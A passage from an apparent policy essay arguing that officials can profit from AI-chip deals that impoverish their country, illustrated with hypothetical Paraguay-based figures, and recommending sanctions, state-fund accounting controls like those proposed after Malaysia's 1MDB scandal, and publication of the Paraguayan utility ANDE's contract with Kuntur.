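Officials can gain from a deal that makes their country poorer. In a hypothetical state with the same figures as the Paraguay case, a listing costs the country about $2.6 billion in total, and excluded buyers pay $6.1 billion in premiums over two years. Suppose a small group of officials receives 1 percent of the premiums, or $61 million, while they and their families bear 0.1 percent of the national loss, or $2.6 million. They would gain even if a listing were certain, although the country should refuse the deal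 if the chance of a listing is above 23 percent. Sanctions on these officials' own bank accounts and travel would deter them more than a loss spread over the whole population.

Good accounting rules can reduce this gap. In his 2027 budget speech, Malaysia's prime minister announced a bill to tighten control of state-owned entities and prevent scandals like the one at 1MDB, a state investment fund from which officials and their associates stole billions of dollars (Malaysiakini's *LANGSUNG* (2026)). A state fund that owns AI chips would need similar controls, because owning the chips would let the country collect the whole premium but would also put that money within reach of the people who run the fund.

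Publishing contracts would help as well. ANDE hasn't released its full agreement with Kuntur, and a former technical manager of the company, Fabián Cáceres Cadogan, told ABC Color that it isn't known whether other bidders had a chance to compete. Power companies often keep such contracts private, so the secrecy isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But without seeing the terms, citizens can't tell whether a tenant is paying a fair price or is an excluded buyer.
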